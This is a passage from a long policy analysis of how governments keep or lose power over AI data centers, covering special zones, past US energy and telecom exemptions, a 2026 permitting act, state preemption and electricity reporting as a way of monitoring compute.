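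| Poland | Zone companies and investors | Tax relief for the life of the zone | Negotiated limits, with the last exemptions for small companies ending in 2011 |
| Bihor County, Romania | Private owners | Ten years, with a treaty behind it | An award of about €82 million plus interest, still in dispute |
| Próspera, Honduras | The developer, largely | Up to 50 years, by law, contract and treaty | Unresolved; the claim is for $1.63 billion |
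| Namibia's export zones | Mixed | A five-year ban on strikes | Nothing, since the ban expired |

Of these, the treaty probably matters most, because it gives an investor a remedy that the host country's parliament and courts can't remove. Public land helps because the government, as landlord, can refuse to renew a lease or attach new terms to it without revoking anything. An expiry date helps only if the government lets the privileges expire, as Namibia did. Poland repeatedly extended them.

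Timing can matter as much as any of these. In 2026, Costa Rica's trade ministry withdrew free-zone status from Quantum Development, the company behind a planned AI data center in Limón. One of its two reasons was that the company had not started operating on time, according to La Nación's *Comex explica por qué retiró el régimen de zona franca*. The deadline gave officials grounds to withdraw the status before the campus was finished. That decision would have been much harder after several billion dollars of construction.

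By these standards, most current measures for AI data centers are closer to Shenzhen than to Próspera. Britain's AI Growth Zones rest on policy that ministers can change. The US Energy Department would remain the landlord at Paducah and could set a fixed term with new conditions at renewal. India's tax holiday carries more risk because it runs until 2047 and benefits foreign companies, some of which may have treaty protection. But India narrowed an earlier privilege in 2011, when it imposed a minimum tax of 18.5 percent on companies in its special economic zones, which it had exempted from the tax six years before.

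A government can also keep its power over AI while promising stability on other matters. It could guarantee a data center's tax rate and land use for 20 years and state in the same contract that the guarantee doesn't cover laws on AI models, access for inspectors or orders to stop a training run. Investors would ask for a better price or a narrower exception, but they would know about the risk before they built. Honduras, by contrast, promised to preserve all the "rights, conditions, procedures and protections" in its zone law, so later governments could change little without facing a legal claim.

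## How earlier exemptions for energy and telecoms fared

Congress has exempted American energy and telecom companies from ordinary rules several times since 1970. Most of those exemptions are still law. Later governments found ways around some of them, but in the most important case this took decades.

### Coal plants that stayed open

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to set pollution limits for new power plants but exempted existing plants until their owners modified them. Congress did this because companies had already invested in those plants and retrofits were expensive, according to the Center for Progressive Regulation (2005). In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, which requires a permit and modern pollution controls before a company builds or substantially modifies a large plant, so unmodified plants remained exempt. Because the exemption was meant to protect existing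 investments rather than speed construction, it resembles permit certainty more than a fast track.

Legislators expected the old coal plants to close soon, but the exemption gave owners a reason to keep them. From 1971 a new coal plant needed either a "scrubber", which removes sulfur from the exhaust, or expensive low-sulfur coal. From 1978 it needed a scrubber whatever coal it burned, as Power Magazine recounts. A scrubber could cost more than $100 million. A utility that repaired a plant from 1960 avoided that cost, and each new standard for its competitors made the old plant more valuable. In 1999 nearly four-fifths of American coal plants dated from before New Source Review. The legal scholars Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke blame the exemption for "grave and lasting consequences for public health" in *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2016).

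The exemption also discouraged improvements. Owners could replace worn parts as routine maintenance, but a plant that received a larger upgrade might be regulated as a new one. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006) pointed out that owners might therefore run old plants longer and put off upgrading them. In a later version of the paper, they found that utilities at risk of enforcement cut investment in vulnerable plants, but found no clear effect on emissions.

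In 2010, forty years after the original act, older fossil-fuel generating units still emitted about 3.6 times as much sulfur dioxide as newer ones for the same amount of electricity. The older units, which began operating in or before 1978, produced 45 percent of the country's fossil-fuel electricity but 75 percent of the sulfur dioxide from fossil-fuel units, according to *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants*, a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

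Old plants did not fully escape the law, since states could still limit their pollution. *New study looks at effects of Clean Air Act on power plants* (Kizielewicz, 2021) describes a study that found large and lasting falls in output and productivity at plants that opened before 1963, while plants that opened later suffered little. The researchers suggest that companies learned from an earlier Clean Air Act, passed in 1963, that regulation was coming, so they chose designs and locations that made it cheaper to comply. A government that expects to regulate AI data centers could similarly announce early that it will want inspections or metering, so that developers can plan for them before construction begins.

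Later governments tried three ways around the exemption. The first was the 1990 acid rain program, which required old plants as well as new ones to hold pollution allowances. It left the exemption in place but put a price on the pollution the exemption allowed.

The second was enforcement. From 1999 the government sued utilities that had rebuilt old plants without permits. By 2012 the EPA had investigated 831 coal-fired units and alleged violations at 467. GAO reported that the agency's 22 settlements required owners to install about $12.8 billion of pollution controls. GAO also found that the EPA lacked a central source of data on which units had New Source Review permits. Enforcement also depended on who was president. In 2003 the Bush administration tried to let owners treat work as routine if it cost no more than 20 percent of a unit's replacement value. A federal appeals court rejected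 that rule in 2006.

The third was to regulate a different pollutant. The EPA's 2012 limits on mercury and other toxic metals applied to existing plants too, and many owners had to choose between retrofitting and closing. Power Magazine's *Congressional Watchdog Foresees Greater Coal Retirements, Fewer Retrofits Through 2025* reports that owners retrofitted less capacity than the GAO had predicted in 2012, and lists low natural gas prices and weak power demand among the reasons for closures.

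Power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions have fallen by more than 90 percent since 1990. This is a real improvement, but it began 20 years after the original exemption and owed a lot to the gas market. Congress has never repealed the exemption.

An AI law that exempted existing data centers until their owners "modified" them would probably lead to similar fights. Owners would call each chip replacement maintenance, even if the new chips made the site ten times as powerful.

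### Fracking and drinking water

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, pumps fluid into rock at high pressure to release oil or gas. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the Safe Drinking Water Act covered the fracking of coal seams in Alabama. Companies feared the ruling would spread to other states. Section 322 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 ended that risk by removing fracking fluids, "other than diesel fuels", from the act's definition of underground injection. Supporters of the exemption wanted legal certainty and argued that states already regulated wells. They could also cite a 2004 EPA study that found little threat to drinking water from fracking coal seams.

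Legislators exempted nearly all uses of fracking based on evidence about one of them. Most of the fracking that followed was of a different kind, in shale and on a much larger scale.

In June 2009 members of both chambers introduced the FRAC Act, which would have repealed the exclusion and made companies disclose their chemicals. Sponsors have reintroduced it several times since, but neither chamber has passed it. By 2009 a growing industry already supported the exclusion, as did the states that taxed that industry.

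States filled part of the gap. Wyoming began to require disclosure of fracking chemicals in 2010, Texas passed a disclosure law in 2011, and more than 20 other states followed, though many let companies withhold trade secrets. Vermont, New York and Maryland banned fracking. After voters in Denton, Texas, banned it in 2014, the state legislature took that power away from every city in the state. How well the law protects drinking water from fracking therefore depends largely on where people live.

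The EPA kept its power to regulate the injection of diesel but was slow to use it. In 2011 Democrats in Congress reported that companies had injected more than 32 million gallons of fluids containing diesel between 2005 and 2009, apparently without permits. The EPA didn't finish its guidance on diesel permits until 2014.

The exclusion also made it harder to learn whether it needed fixing. A company that needs no federal permit doesn't have to tell federal officials where it will drill or what it will inject. In 2016 the EPA concluded that fracking can affect drinking water in some circumstances but it had too little data to estimate how often this happens nationally.

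### Drilling without a new environmental study

Section 390 of the same 2005 act created categorical exclusions for five kinds of oil and gas work, mostly on federal land. For example, the Bureau of Land Management could approve a well without a new NEPA study if someone had drilled at the same place within the past five years. Congress wanted faster approvals in fields that officials had already studied.

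In a 2009 audit, the GAO found that the bureau had used these exclusions for more than a quarter of the drilling permits it approved between 2006 and 2008, and had often broken the law or its own guidance. Some offices had approved several wells under one exclusion, or had used an exclusion after the five years had run out. The GAO found no sign of deliberate abuse and blamed unclear rules.

The bureau tried to tighten the system in 2010 by telling staff to check first for unusual circumstances, such as a threatened species at the site. A federal judge in Wyoming threw out that instruction in 2011 because the bureau had not asked for public comment, and the exclusions are still law.

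*Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward* (Adelman, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites a study which found that wells approved under these exemptions did significantly more environmental damage than wells that had a fuller review. One reason was that officials approved the wells piece by piece, so companies built more roads and drilling pads than they needed. Adelman and colleagues add that Congress may lack the expertise to know which actions are harmless, whereas agencies base their own exclusions on experience. An agency can also correct its own exclusions, but only Congress can change the several new ones that the 2026 permitting act put into statute.

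### Cell towers and radio waves

In the 1990s phone companies needed thousands of new towers, and some residents opposed them because they feared the radio waves. Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996 partly to speed up new networks, and section 704 of the act stopped local governments from rejecting towers because of those fears. It forbids states and localities to regulate towers "on the basis of the environmental effects of radio frequency emissions" as long as the towers meet the limits set by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

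Localities kept most of their other zoning powers. A county can still refuse a tower because it is ugly or in the wrong place, as long as it gives written reasons supported by evidence and doesn't keep phone service out altogether. But in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled against Loudoun County, Virginia, partly because the county's written reasons cited residents' worries about emissions.

The clause still works as Congress intended. In April 2022 the board of health in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, ordered Verizon to deal with a tower that neighbors blamed for headaches and nausea. Verizon sued, and by June the board had withdrawn its order.

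Attempts to weaken the clause have failed. Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont introduced bills in the late 1990s to give localities more control over towers, but Congress didn't pass them. Later changes favored the phone companies. The FCC set deadlines for local decisions in 2009, Congress required localities to approve many changes to existing towers in 2012, and the FCC shortened some of its deadlines in 2018.

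If the federal limits on radiofrequency exposure are wrong, only federal officials can correct them. The FCC adopted the limits in 1996 and decided in 2019 to keep them. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC had not properly explained why it dismissed evidence of harms other than cancer, but the court left the limits in force, so towns still couldn't set their own. Most health agencies consider exposure below the limits safe, and the weak evidence of harm may be one reason the clause barring local limits has lasted. The clause would have lasted just as easily if the evidence had been stronger and the FCC had been slow to act on it.

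### Dams that need a new license

A private hydropower dam usually needs a license from FERC. Since 1920, federal law has limited these licenses to 50 years, and renewals last 30 to 50 years. When a license expires, the owner has no right to renew it on the same terms.

A dam owner who wants to continue must notify FERC at least five years before the license expires. The owner then studies the dam's effects on fish, water and recreation, and applies for a new license at least two years before the old one expires. Other agencies can add conditions, which FERC has to include even if it disagrees with them. Federal fish agencies can require a ladder or another way past the dam, managers of federal land can set conditions to protect that land, and the state must certify that the project meets its water standards. FERC then weighs everything else and decides whether to grant the license.

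Renewal lets Congress change the rules for old dams without revoking their licenses. In 1986 it required FERC to give fish, wildlife and recreation the same consideration as electricity. Many dams had been licensed when officials hardly thought about fish. The new law applied to each of them as its license expired, including roughly 160 in 1993 alone. Owners had to release more water, build fish passages or open land to the public. They couldn't claim that the government had broken a promise, because their licenses had always been for a fixed number of years.

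The government can also refuse to renew a license, as FERC did in 1997 with Edwards Dam in Maine. It ordered the dam's removal, and workers breached the dam in 1999. On the Klamath River, in Oregon and California, federal agencies instead required the power company PacifiCorp to build fish passages as a condition of renewal. Removing four of its dams was cheaper for the company than building the passages, and crews finished removing them in 2024.

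The Klamath dams also show that an owner can keep operating under old terms after a license expires. Their license ran out in 2006, but FERC let them operate on annual licenses with the same terms until it approved their removal in 2022. Owners dislike the delay as well, because renewal often takes more than seven years and a company may put off investing in a dam until it knows what it will have to build.

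### Water permits that last twice as long

The 2026 permitting act weakens a similar source of leverage over water pollution. Anyone who discharges wastewater into a river needs a Clean Water Act permit. Until now, these permits could last at most five years, and officials used the latest standards to write each new one. Permits for more than 5,500 wastewater plants expire between 2026 and 2028, according to Water Online's *Your Next NPDES Permit Won't Look Like Your Last One*. Many of the new permits will have tighter limits on nutrients or ammonia, and some states will add limits on PFAS, the long-lasting chemicals used in nonstick coatings.

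The House had already approved the 2026 act's ten-year term as part of the PERMIT Act, a separate water bill, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *House Approves Sweeping Clean Water Act Reforms*. Regulators have such a backlog of permits that many expire years before anyone renews them. In a House debate reproduced in Vote Smart's *Creating Confidence in Clean Water Permitting Act*, supporters said a ten-year term would clear the backlog and give public works time to plan and build.

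In December 2025 Representative John Garamendi of California proposed a narrower alternative, with ten-year permits for states and municipalities and five-year permits for everyone else (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to H.R. 3898, as Reported*, 2025). A city could have financed a sewage plant over a longer period, while a private company would still have had to renew its permit every five years. In a letter to Congress with 92 other groups, Waterkeeper Alliance (2026) objected that the ten-year term in the 2026 bill would limit regulators' ability to respond to new science or changes in a river.

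If a gigawatt data center campus gets a permit in 2027 to discharge its cooling water, officials may not review it until 2037, whereas the old law would have required a review by 2032. By 2037, the owner will probably have replaced the chips twice and may be using far more water. Many data centers don't need this permit because they send their wastewater to a public sewage plant. The longer permit term still affects them indirectly, because a sewage plant usually tightens its limits on industrial customers when its own permit gets stricter.

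If ten years is a maximum, as five was, a state that wants more frequent reviews can still issue shorter permits. Expiry dates have also become more useful, because Section 1401 of the act makes it hard for federal agencies to revoke or change a permit before it expires.

### Do permits cause most of the delay?

All these exemptions reduced governments' power somewhat. Whether they were worth it depends partly on how much time they saved, and researchers disagree about how long permits delay projects.

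Adelman and colleagues argue that federal environmental permits are rarely the main problem. Their evidence mostly concerns wind farms, solar farms and power lines. Only about 1 percent of federal actions under NEPA need a full impact statement. In a survey of wind and solar developers, environmental rules caused the delay or cancellation of fewer than 15 percent of projects. The Army Corps handles about 97 percent of its wetland approvals through general permits, which cover whole categories of work. Between 2010 and 2021, opponents used federal environmental laws to sue over about 3 percent of wind projects and less than 1 percent of solar projects.

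The four researchers instead blame most delays on too few agency staff, inconsistent policies between offices, and a growing patchwork of state and local rules. Two of them worked on some of the cases they discuss while at the Justice Department, so they know the litigation well but are not entirely detached from it.

Lawsuits can be rare overall and still common among the most contentious projects. The study by Resources for the Future found court challenges to be far more common than the lawsuit figures show, but it counted only projects that had completed a full impact statement. Few projects need one, and those that do tend to be large, on federal land or in sensitive places.

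The same confusion affects a popular White House figure, reported by Joule Post, of 4.5 years for the average permitting review of an energy project. Adelman and colleagues give 4.5 years as the average for full impact statements, with a median of 3.5 years. Shorter environmental assessments take between a year and 18 months, and an exclusion can take a day or two.

Permitting reformers reply that even occasional delays are very expensive. Ellis, Antonini and colleagues (2026), in *Building Energy Dominance*, a paper from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, call delay "a hidden tax on American building". They cite an industry estimate that delay costs manufacturers at least $7.9 billion a year, and another analysis that found $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion of infrastructure investment in the federal permitting process. Smaller projects are affected too, they argue, citing a survey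 in which 63 percent of manufacturers had run into permitting problems when they added or changed equipment.

The trillion-dollar figure measures the value of projects under review, including those moving at a normal pace, so it isn't the cost of delay. Reformers have a better argument, which is that a developer who expects a lawsuit may avoid federal land or never propose a project, and a count of court cases will miss that.

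For data centers, the evidence favors Adelman's side, since most are on private land and their worst delays usually involve power. Power plants and storage projects completed between 2018 and 2024 took a median of about 4.5 years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. Joule Post, which is sympathetic to the 2026 act, concedes that a permitting law can't speed up grid studies.

Ellis and colleagues also want to widen the exemption Congress gave existing power plants more than fifty years ago. They favor a bill under which a change to an existing plant would trigger New Source Review only if it increased the plant's hourly emissions above their highest level in the past ten years. For example, an old plant that emits 2 tons of sulfur dioxide an hour and runs for 5,000 hours a year emits 10,000 tons annually. If its owner replaced worn-out parts and ran it for 7,000 hours,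 it would emit 14,000 tons a year but need no review, because its hourly rate would be the same. Regulators now generally count annual emissions, so an upgrade like this can trigger a review.

### What made repair more likely

Congress never repealed any of the four exemptions. Where governments regained some control, they used a different law or regulator. With hydropower, they only had to wait for the license to expire.

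| Measure | Did it expire? | Who else could act? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal plants spared in 1970 and 1977 | Only when an owner modified a plant | States, and the EPA under other parts of the law | Pollution fell sharply, mostly after 1990 |
| Fracking exclusion, 2005 | No | States | Strict rules or bans in some states, light ones in others |
| Drilling exclusions, 2005 | No | Only the agency that used them, and a court blocked its attempt | Still in force |
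| Limit on local control of cell towers, 1996 | No | Only the FCC | Still in force, with further limits on local power |
| Hydropower licenses | Yes, after 30 to 50 years | Fish agencies, land managers and states | New conditions at renewal, and sometimes removal |

Whether opponents could turn to another regulator seems to have mattered most. Fracking and cell towers both had determined opponents, and bills in Congress failed in both cases. Opponents of fracking could still turn to their state governments, and some won bans, while opponents of cell towers had only the federal agency whose limits they distrusted. For AI, this makes an exemption from federal permits less worrying than a federal law that also stops states from acting.

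Exempting existing sites did harm even where other regulators could step in, because it gave owners a reason to keep old plants and defend their special treatment. A rule that covers old and new data centers equally would avoid this, and it could give owners a few years to comply.

Expiry dates were the most orderly way to change the terms, but hydropower licenses last far too long for AI. A data center given a 30-year license in 2027 would not come up for renewal until 2057. A term closer to the four-year life of the chips would suit data centers better.

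## Who holds power after federal preemption, and whether they can use it

Opponents of fracking could turn to their states because Congress had exempted wells from one federal law without limiting what states could do. Whether people worried about AI can do the same depends on which powers Congress preempts. It could stop states and localities from deciding where data centers and power lines go, or it could stop states from regulating AI models. The 2026 permitting act takes some siting decisions away from states and localities, mostly for power lines, and does not preempt state AI laws.

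### Siting power and AI laws

A state would lose more power over AI if Congress preempted its AI laws than if Congress preempted its control over where data centers go. If California lost only its siting power, it couldn't keep a gigawatt campus out, but its frontier-AI law could still make the AI developer publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. If it lost only the frontier-AI law, it could refuse the campus but couldn't regulate the models trained there, or models that a company trained in Texas and sold to Californians. Courts would probably strike down a zoning condition about model tests, so a state with only siting power can slow AI development but can't set rules for it.

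A large budget bill that the House passed in May 2025 mixed the two. It included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Center for American Progress Action, which is critical of broad preemption, points out that the bill's definitions covered physical parts of AI systems as well as software, so the moratorium could have blocked state laws on data centers. The moratorium exempted state laws that made AI data centers easier to build, so a state could have loosened its rules for data centers but perhaps not tightened them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

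President Trump tried again on December 11, 2025, with an executive order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A president can't cancel a state law, so the order works indirectly. In it, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold leftover broadband money from the states that had them. He also told White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws.

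That draft was to leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and "AI compute and data center infrastructure". The data center exception did not cover "generally applicable permitting reforms", so the draft could still include them. Under those instructions, the White House wouldn't ask Congress to stop a state from restricting data centers as such, but it could ask for new permitting rules that applied to data centers along with pipelines, factories and other projects. The 2026 permitting act fits that description fairly well, although it came from senators of both parties.

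In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations, which again proposed preempting state laws on AI development but leaving zoning of AI infrastructure to the states. The main state laws, in California and New York, were still law in early December.

The order's main theory for lawsuits against those laws is that they unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on pork, even though nearly all the farms it affected were in other states. A broad federal ban on state AI laws also looks less likely once Democrats take over both chambers in January, since most of them opposed the earlier attempts. Congress might still replace the state laws with a federal one. That would increase government's power over AI if the federal law were stricter, and reduce it if Congress blocked the state laws and imposed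 few rules of its own.

### What the 2026 act moved to Washington

States normally decide where power lines go. A line that crosses three states needs approval from all three, including any state that would host the towers without using the power. Missouri's regulators twice refused the Grain Belt Express, a line meant to carry Kansas wind power east, before approving it in 2019.

Congress gave FERC more power over such lines in 2005, in a law that *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026) describes as the last to make major changes to federal permitting. FERC could hardly use this power, because the Energy Department first had to designate an area where the grid was congested, and in 2009 a federal appeals court held that FERC couldn't approve a line that a state had rejected. Congress fixed the second problem in 2021, but by 2025 FERC had not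 permitted any lines this way.

The new act removes the Energy Department's step. FERC can now permit an interstate line that it considers "necessary in the national interest" and decide how to divide the cost (Camacho and Tamborrino, 2026, *Congress notched the permitting reform win*). The power may influence state regulators even if FERC rarely uses it. Devin Hartman, who runs the Lighthouse Energy Institute, a think tank, expects them to approve more lines themselves so that FERC doesn't choose a different route. King and colleagues projected from the September draft that lines between regions would be built at nearly three times the recent rate.

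FERC has been more cautious about the data centers themselves. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked the commission to take charge of connecting large customers to the transmission system. In June 2026 FERC declined to take that authority from the states but put the grid operators on a "short leash" (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find their own (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

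The grid operators responded to FERC's June order in November. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, proposed to study new power plants and new large customers in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC had not specified in that order who pays for the network upgrades that data centers need, and consumer advocates from five states complained about the omission (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

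The act orders FERC to settle that. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations for the imagined gigawatt campus, which will use a tenth of the utility's power. If all customers pay in proportion to their use, the campus pays $100 million and everyone else pays $900 million. Under the act, the campus should pay the whole billion. Senator Heinrich's office cites an estimate that data centers would pay about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*).

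An earlier House bill would have let state regulators consider a federal standard on these costs and then reject it, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*. The new act gives FERC a stronger position. States still set the rates that utilities charge customers, though, and FERC will have to determine where its rule stops applying.

None of this lets FERC bargain over AI. Federal law requires it to keep rates just and reasonable and to avoid undue discrimination between customers, so it couldn't charge a company more for refusing to have a model tested.

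Congress may soon narrow the cost rule. On December 3, the day Trump signed the act, the Senate passed an amendment that would exempt data centers that mainly provide internet access, telecommunications or related services. Johnson (2026), a critic of the act, reports in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* that the House will probably vote on the amendment on December 8. Earthjustice thinks the exemption could cover all cloud services and the companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for customers, though it says the effect is uncertain.

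If courts accepted that broad reading, a site that only trained models would pay for its grid upgrades, while one that mainly ran models to answer users' questions might not. FERC or the utility would need to know what each data center's chips were mainly doing, which ordinary permitting doesn't require anyone to find out. They might therefore learn more about AI from the loophole than from the rule it weakened.

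States also lose some of their power over water. Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a federal agency can't approve a project that may discharge into a river or wetland until the state certifies that the project will meet water-quality standards, or gives up its right to decide. New York used this power in 2016 to refuse the Constitution gas pipeline, and its developers abandoned it in 2020. A state could use the power the same way against the wetland permit for the imagined campus or a new pipeline to its turbines.

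Liu and colleagues report that the act scales back this power. The campaigning newsletter The Politics Chicks (2026) reports in *The BAAJA Bill, Explained in 5 Minutes* that states would need "clear and convincing evidence" to refuse. That standard would be hard to meet for a state that has to decide before construction, when most of the evidence is the developer's own forecasts.

| Power | Who held it before the act | Who holds it now |
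|---|---|---|
| Zoning of data centers on private land | Cities and counties, under state law | The same |
| Retail electricity rates and large power contracts | State commissions | State commissions, within FERC's new cost rule |
| Routes of interstate power lines | Mostly states | States, but FERC can permit lines in the national interest |
| Water-quality certification | States and some tribes | The same, with less room to refuse |
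| Who pays for transmission upgrades | Utilities, grid operators, states and FERC | FERC sets the rule for large data centers |
| Regulation of AI models | States, and Congress if it acts | The same |

### What states and localities kept

The act doesn't override local zoning of data centers, and voters used that power in November 2026. By Ballotpedia's count, 40 of 41 local measures went against data centers. Liu and colleagues count more than 40 successful pauses and restrictions, including at least 17 total bans. Several more places will vote by early 2027. These places aren't typical of the country, because residents who already oppose data centers are the most likely to get such a measure onto a ballot. But opposition is common elsewhere too. In a September Pew Research Center survey, about three in five Americans said they wouldn't want a new data center in their community.

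A ban mostly affects future projects. State law determines whether it also binds a data center that already has approval, as in the dispute over Trenton's power cap.

Democrats who had promised to pause or restrict data centers won governorships in at least nine states, including Georgia, Texas and New Mexico. Their powers differ by state; for example, the governor of Texas appoints utility commissioners, but in Georgia voters elect them. Some of these governors campaigned on renewable energy requirements, which would change how a data center gets its electricity but not what it computes.

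State utility commissions can discourage a project without banning it. In July 2025 Ohio's commission approved new terms for large data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio. For up to 12 years, these data centers must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they request, even if they use less. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, presumably because many had been speculative. Other states are adopting similar rules, but Martucci (2026) reports in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* that utilities' profit model is one complication. Utilities usually earn a return on what they build, so they have a reason to welcome customers who need a lot of new equipment.

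Data Center Watch, a monitor run by the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, counted at least 106 data centers that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026. They represented about $198 billion of planned investment, more than the $156 billion estimated for all of 2025. That averages 53 projects and $99 billion a quarter, compared with 20 projects of about the same total value in the second quarter of 2025. If the two counts used similar methods, opponents were blocking or delaying many more projects, but smaller ones. Like the earlier figures, the total includes projects that may still go ahead.

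The opposition has also made some projects less secret. Liu and colleagues report that Amazon has stopped circulating nondisclosure agreements about pending projects to shed its reputation for secrecy. Local officials can now tell residents when Amazon is behind a proposed project, which strengthens a county's negotiating position even if its legal powers stay the same.

A state can still take these powers from its own localities, as West Virginia did in 2025 for state-certified data centers. The host county gets about 30 percent of the property tax from a certified site, and the rest goes to state funds and other counties.

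The state also controls what residents can find out. A developer applied for an air permit for a large gas plant to power data centers in Tucker County and redacted much of the application as confidential. The state still issued the permit in August 2025. West Virginia has more legal authority over data centers than it had before the law, but it has used that authority to attract them.

### More work for fewer staff

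The federal agencies that gained power have a lot to do before they can use it. FERC has to write at least eight rules under the act. Matthew Christiansen, its former general counsel, told Camacho and Tamborrino that this was "the most significant workload ever put on FERC". The agency must also decide on the grid operators' November proposals. It lost more than 10 percent of its staff in 2025 and now has about 1,500 people. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, says the commission is ready to deliver efficient decisions.

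Hartman expects FERC to rely heavily on outsiders to check its ideas. Public comments are a normal part of rulemaking, and courts can strike down a rule that ignores serious objections. But the companies the rules will affect are the best able to submit detailed engineering and cost studies. The Data Center Coalition and the Edison Electric Institute, which represent data center companies and utilities, plan to take part. A consumer advocate's office with a handful of staff can't match them on eight rules at once.

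The president also has more influence over FERC than its formal independence suggests. FERC has up to five commissioners, with no more than three from one party, and the president chooses the chair. Since February 2025, an executive order has also required independent agencies to send their major rules to the White House for review. Moving power from a state to FERC therefore gives some of it to the president. A later president could use that power to be stricter with data centers, but changing a finished rule takes another rulemaking and probably another lawsuit.

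The act also sets deadlines for environmental agencies at nearly every stage of a NEPA review and punishes officials who miss them. Their agency may have to reassign staff, and if the delay lasts long enough, the head of a key permitting agency can't travel more than 25 miles from headquarters. A shortage of staff or money is not an excuse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026). The act does excuse delays caused by events such as natural disasters, national emergencies and government shutdowns of more than two weeks.

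Many of these agencies have shrunk. In July 2025 the EPA said it would have 12,448 employees, down from 16,155 that January. The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to authorize and appropriate enough money to restore what the agencies have lost.

A later article, the Federation of American Scientists' *BAAJA Assumes a Government We Haven't Built Yet (But Should)* (2026), argues more broadly that the act tracks how quickly agencies finish reviews, through deadlines, penalties and a public tracker, but contains little to check whether the decisions were good. For an official with too few staff and a fixed deadline, approving the developer's proposal is the easiest way to satisfy the act, and refusing is riskier. Bookbinder argues that under the November text a permit denial is presumed unlawful, while courts still presume that an approval is correct.

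Supporters reasonably reply that less procedure means less work. Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) predicts that the bill will reduce burdens on federal agencies, and the analyst Alex Mechanick calls it "first and foremost a state capacity bill". Officials who no longer have to write a thousand pages to survive a lawsuit can spend that time on the projects that need attention. The Congressional Research Service also lists a subtitle on hiring and retention in the bill as introduced.

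Both sides may be right about different years. The simpler process won't save agencies much time until they rewrite their procedures, which they must do by June 2027, and FERC writes its rules. Agencies will probably be weakest in 2027 and 2028, while companies are building many of the data centers now planned. Any staff time the act frees up will be that of hydrologists, lawyers and power engineers, so if Congress later passes a law on AI models, the agency that enforces it will still have to hire people who can test the models.

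### What nobody writes down when a review is skipped

A full NEPA study of the imagined campus would describe its buildings, water supply, power demand, generators and pipelines, along with the alternatives officials considered. Anyone could read a draft and comment on it. If the project falls under a categorical exclusion, the agency may write only a short memo, or nothing that the public sees. The county may have some of the same facts in its zoning file, but a nondisclosure agreement can keep them from the public.

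The act also lets officials conducting the remaining reviews ignore scientific or technical research that becomes public after they announce the review. Suppose the Army Corps announces a full study of the campus in early 2027, and that summer researchers publish evidence that the campus's type of cooling system harms a local river. Under the clause that Bookbinder quotes, the Corps could leave that evidence out even if a neighbor submitted it before the comment deadline. The NEPA clause only removes a duty, so officials can still consider newer research if they choose, though Earthjustice says the bill prohibits agencies from considering new information under several statutes.

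The loss to AI oversight is fairly small. Most data centers never needed a NEPA study, and a study wouldn't have listed the chips or the models. Several years before a site opened, though, a study might have shown how much power it would use, which would give AI regulators an early warning of how large a training run the site could support. The documents agencies still produce may become easier to search, since the bill as introduced required common data standards for electronic reviews.

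### What the new electricity data could reveal

Section 2114 of the act, which provides for collecting data on "computational load entities", could replace some of that information. The clearest duty falls on utilities, which, according to a fact sheet cited by Edwards, would have to report their electricity sales to data centers separately. The federal government's annual survey of utilities now divides sales among residential, commercial, industrial and transportation customers, so most sales to data centers are combined with sales to offices and shops in the commercial total. The new reports would provide national figures based on meter readings instead of estimates.

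For monitoring AI, the power use of a single site would be much more useful than a state total. If a rural utility serves only one data center, its report would show roughly how much power that site used. In northern Virginia, one utility serves many data centers, so its total would give little information about any one of them.

Even an annual electricity figure for a single site can't show what its chips were used for. Suppose the imagined campus has 500,000 chips, each using 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, and each performing 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second during training. Together they would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's frontier-AI law, in about 56 hours, and could do so more than 150 times in a year of continuous work. The site's annual electricity use would be about the same whether the owner trained dozens of such models,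 trained one very large model, or only answered customers' questions. The figure would show that the site could train a frontier model, but a satellite photograph of a gigawatt campus would also suggest that.

The reports would also miss electricity that data centers generate for themselves. If only utilities report, a campus with its own gas plant and no grid connection would not appear in the data. The EPA's guidance on islanded power exempts the same plants from continuous emissions reports, so both measures of a site's activity would be missing.

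Other proposals would fill some of these gaps:

| Source | Who would report | What it would add | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2114 | Utilities | Electricity sold to data centers | Power from a site's own plant |
| California bill of January 2026 | Data center owners, every month | Energy efficiency, water use, and fuel burned in on-site generators | Sites in other states |
| PJM's proposed registry | Large power users in 13 states | Which sites use the most power | Sites outside PJM's grid |
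| Reliability rules proposed in November | Large computing sites or their utilities, depending on the final rules | Possibly, how a site's demand changes from second to second | Whose model is running |

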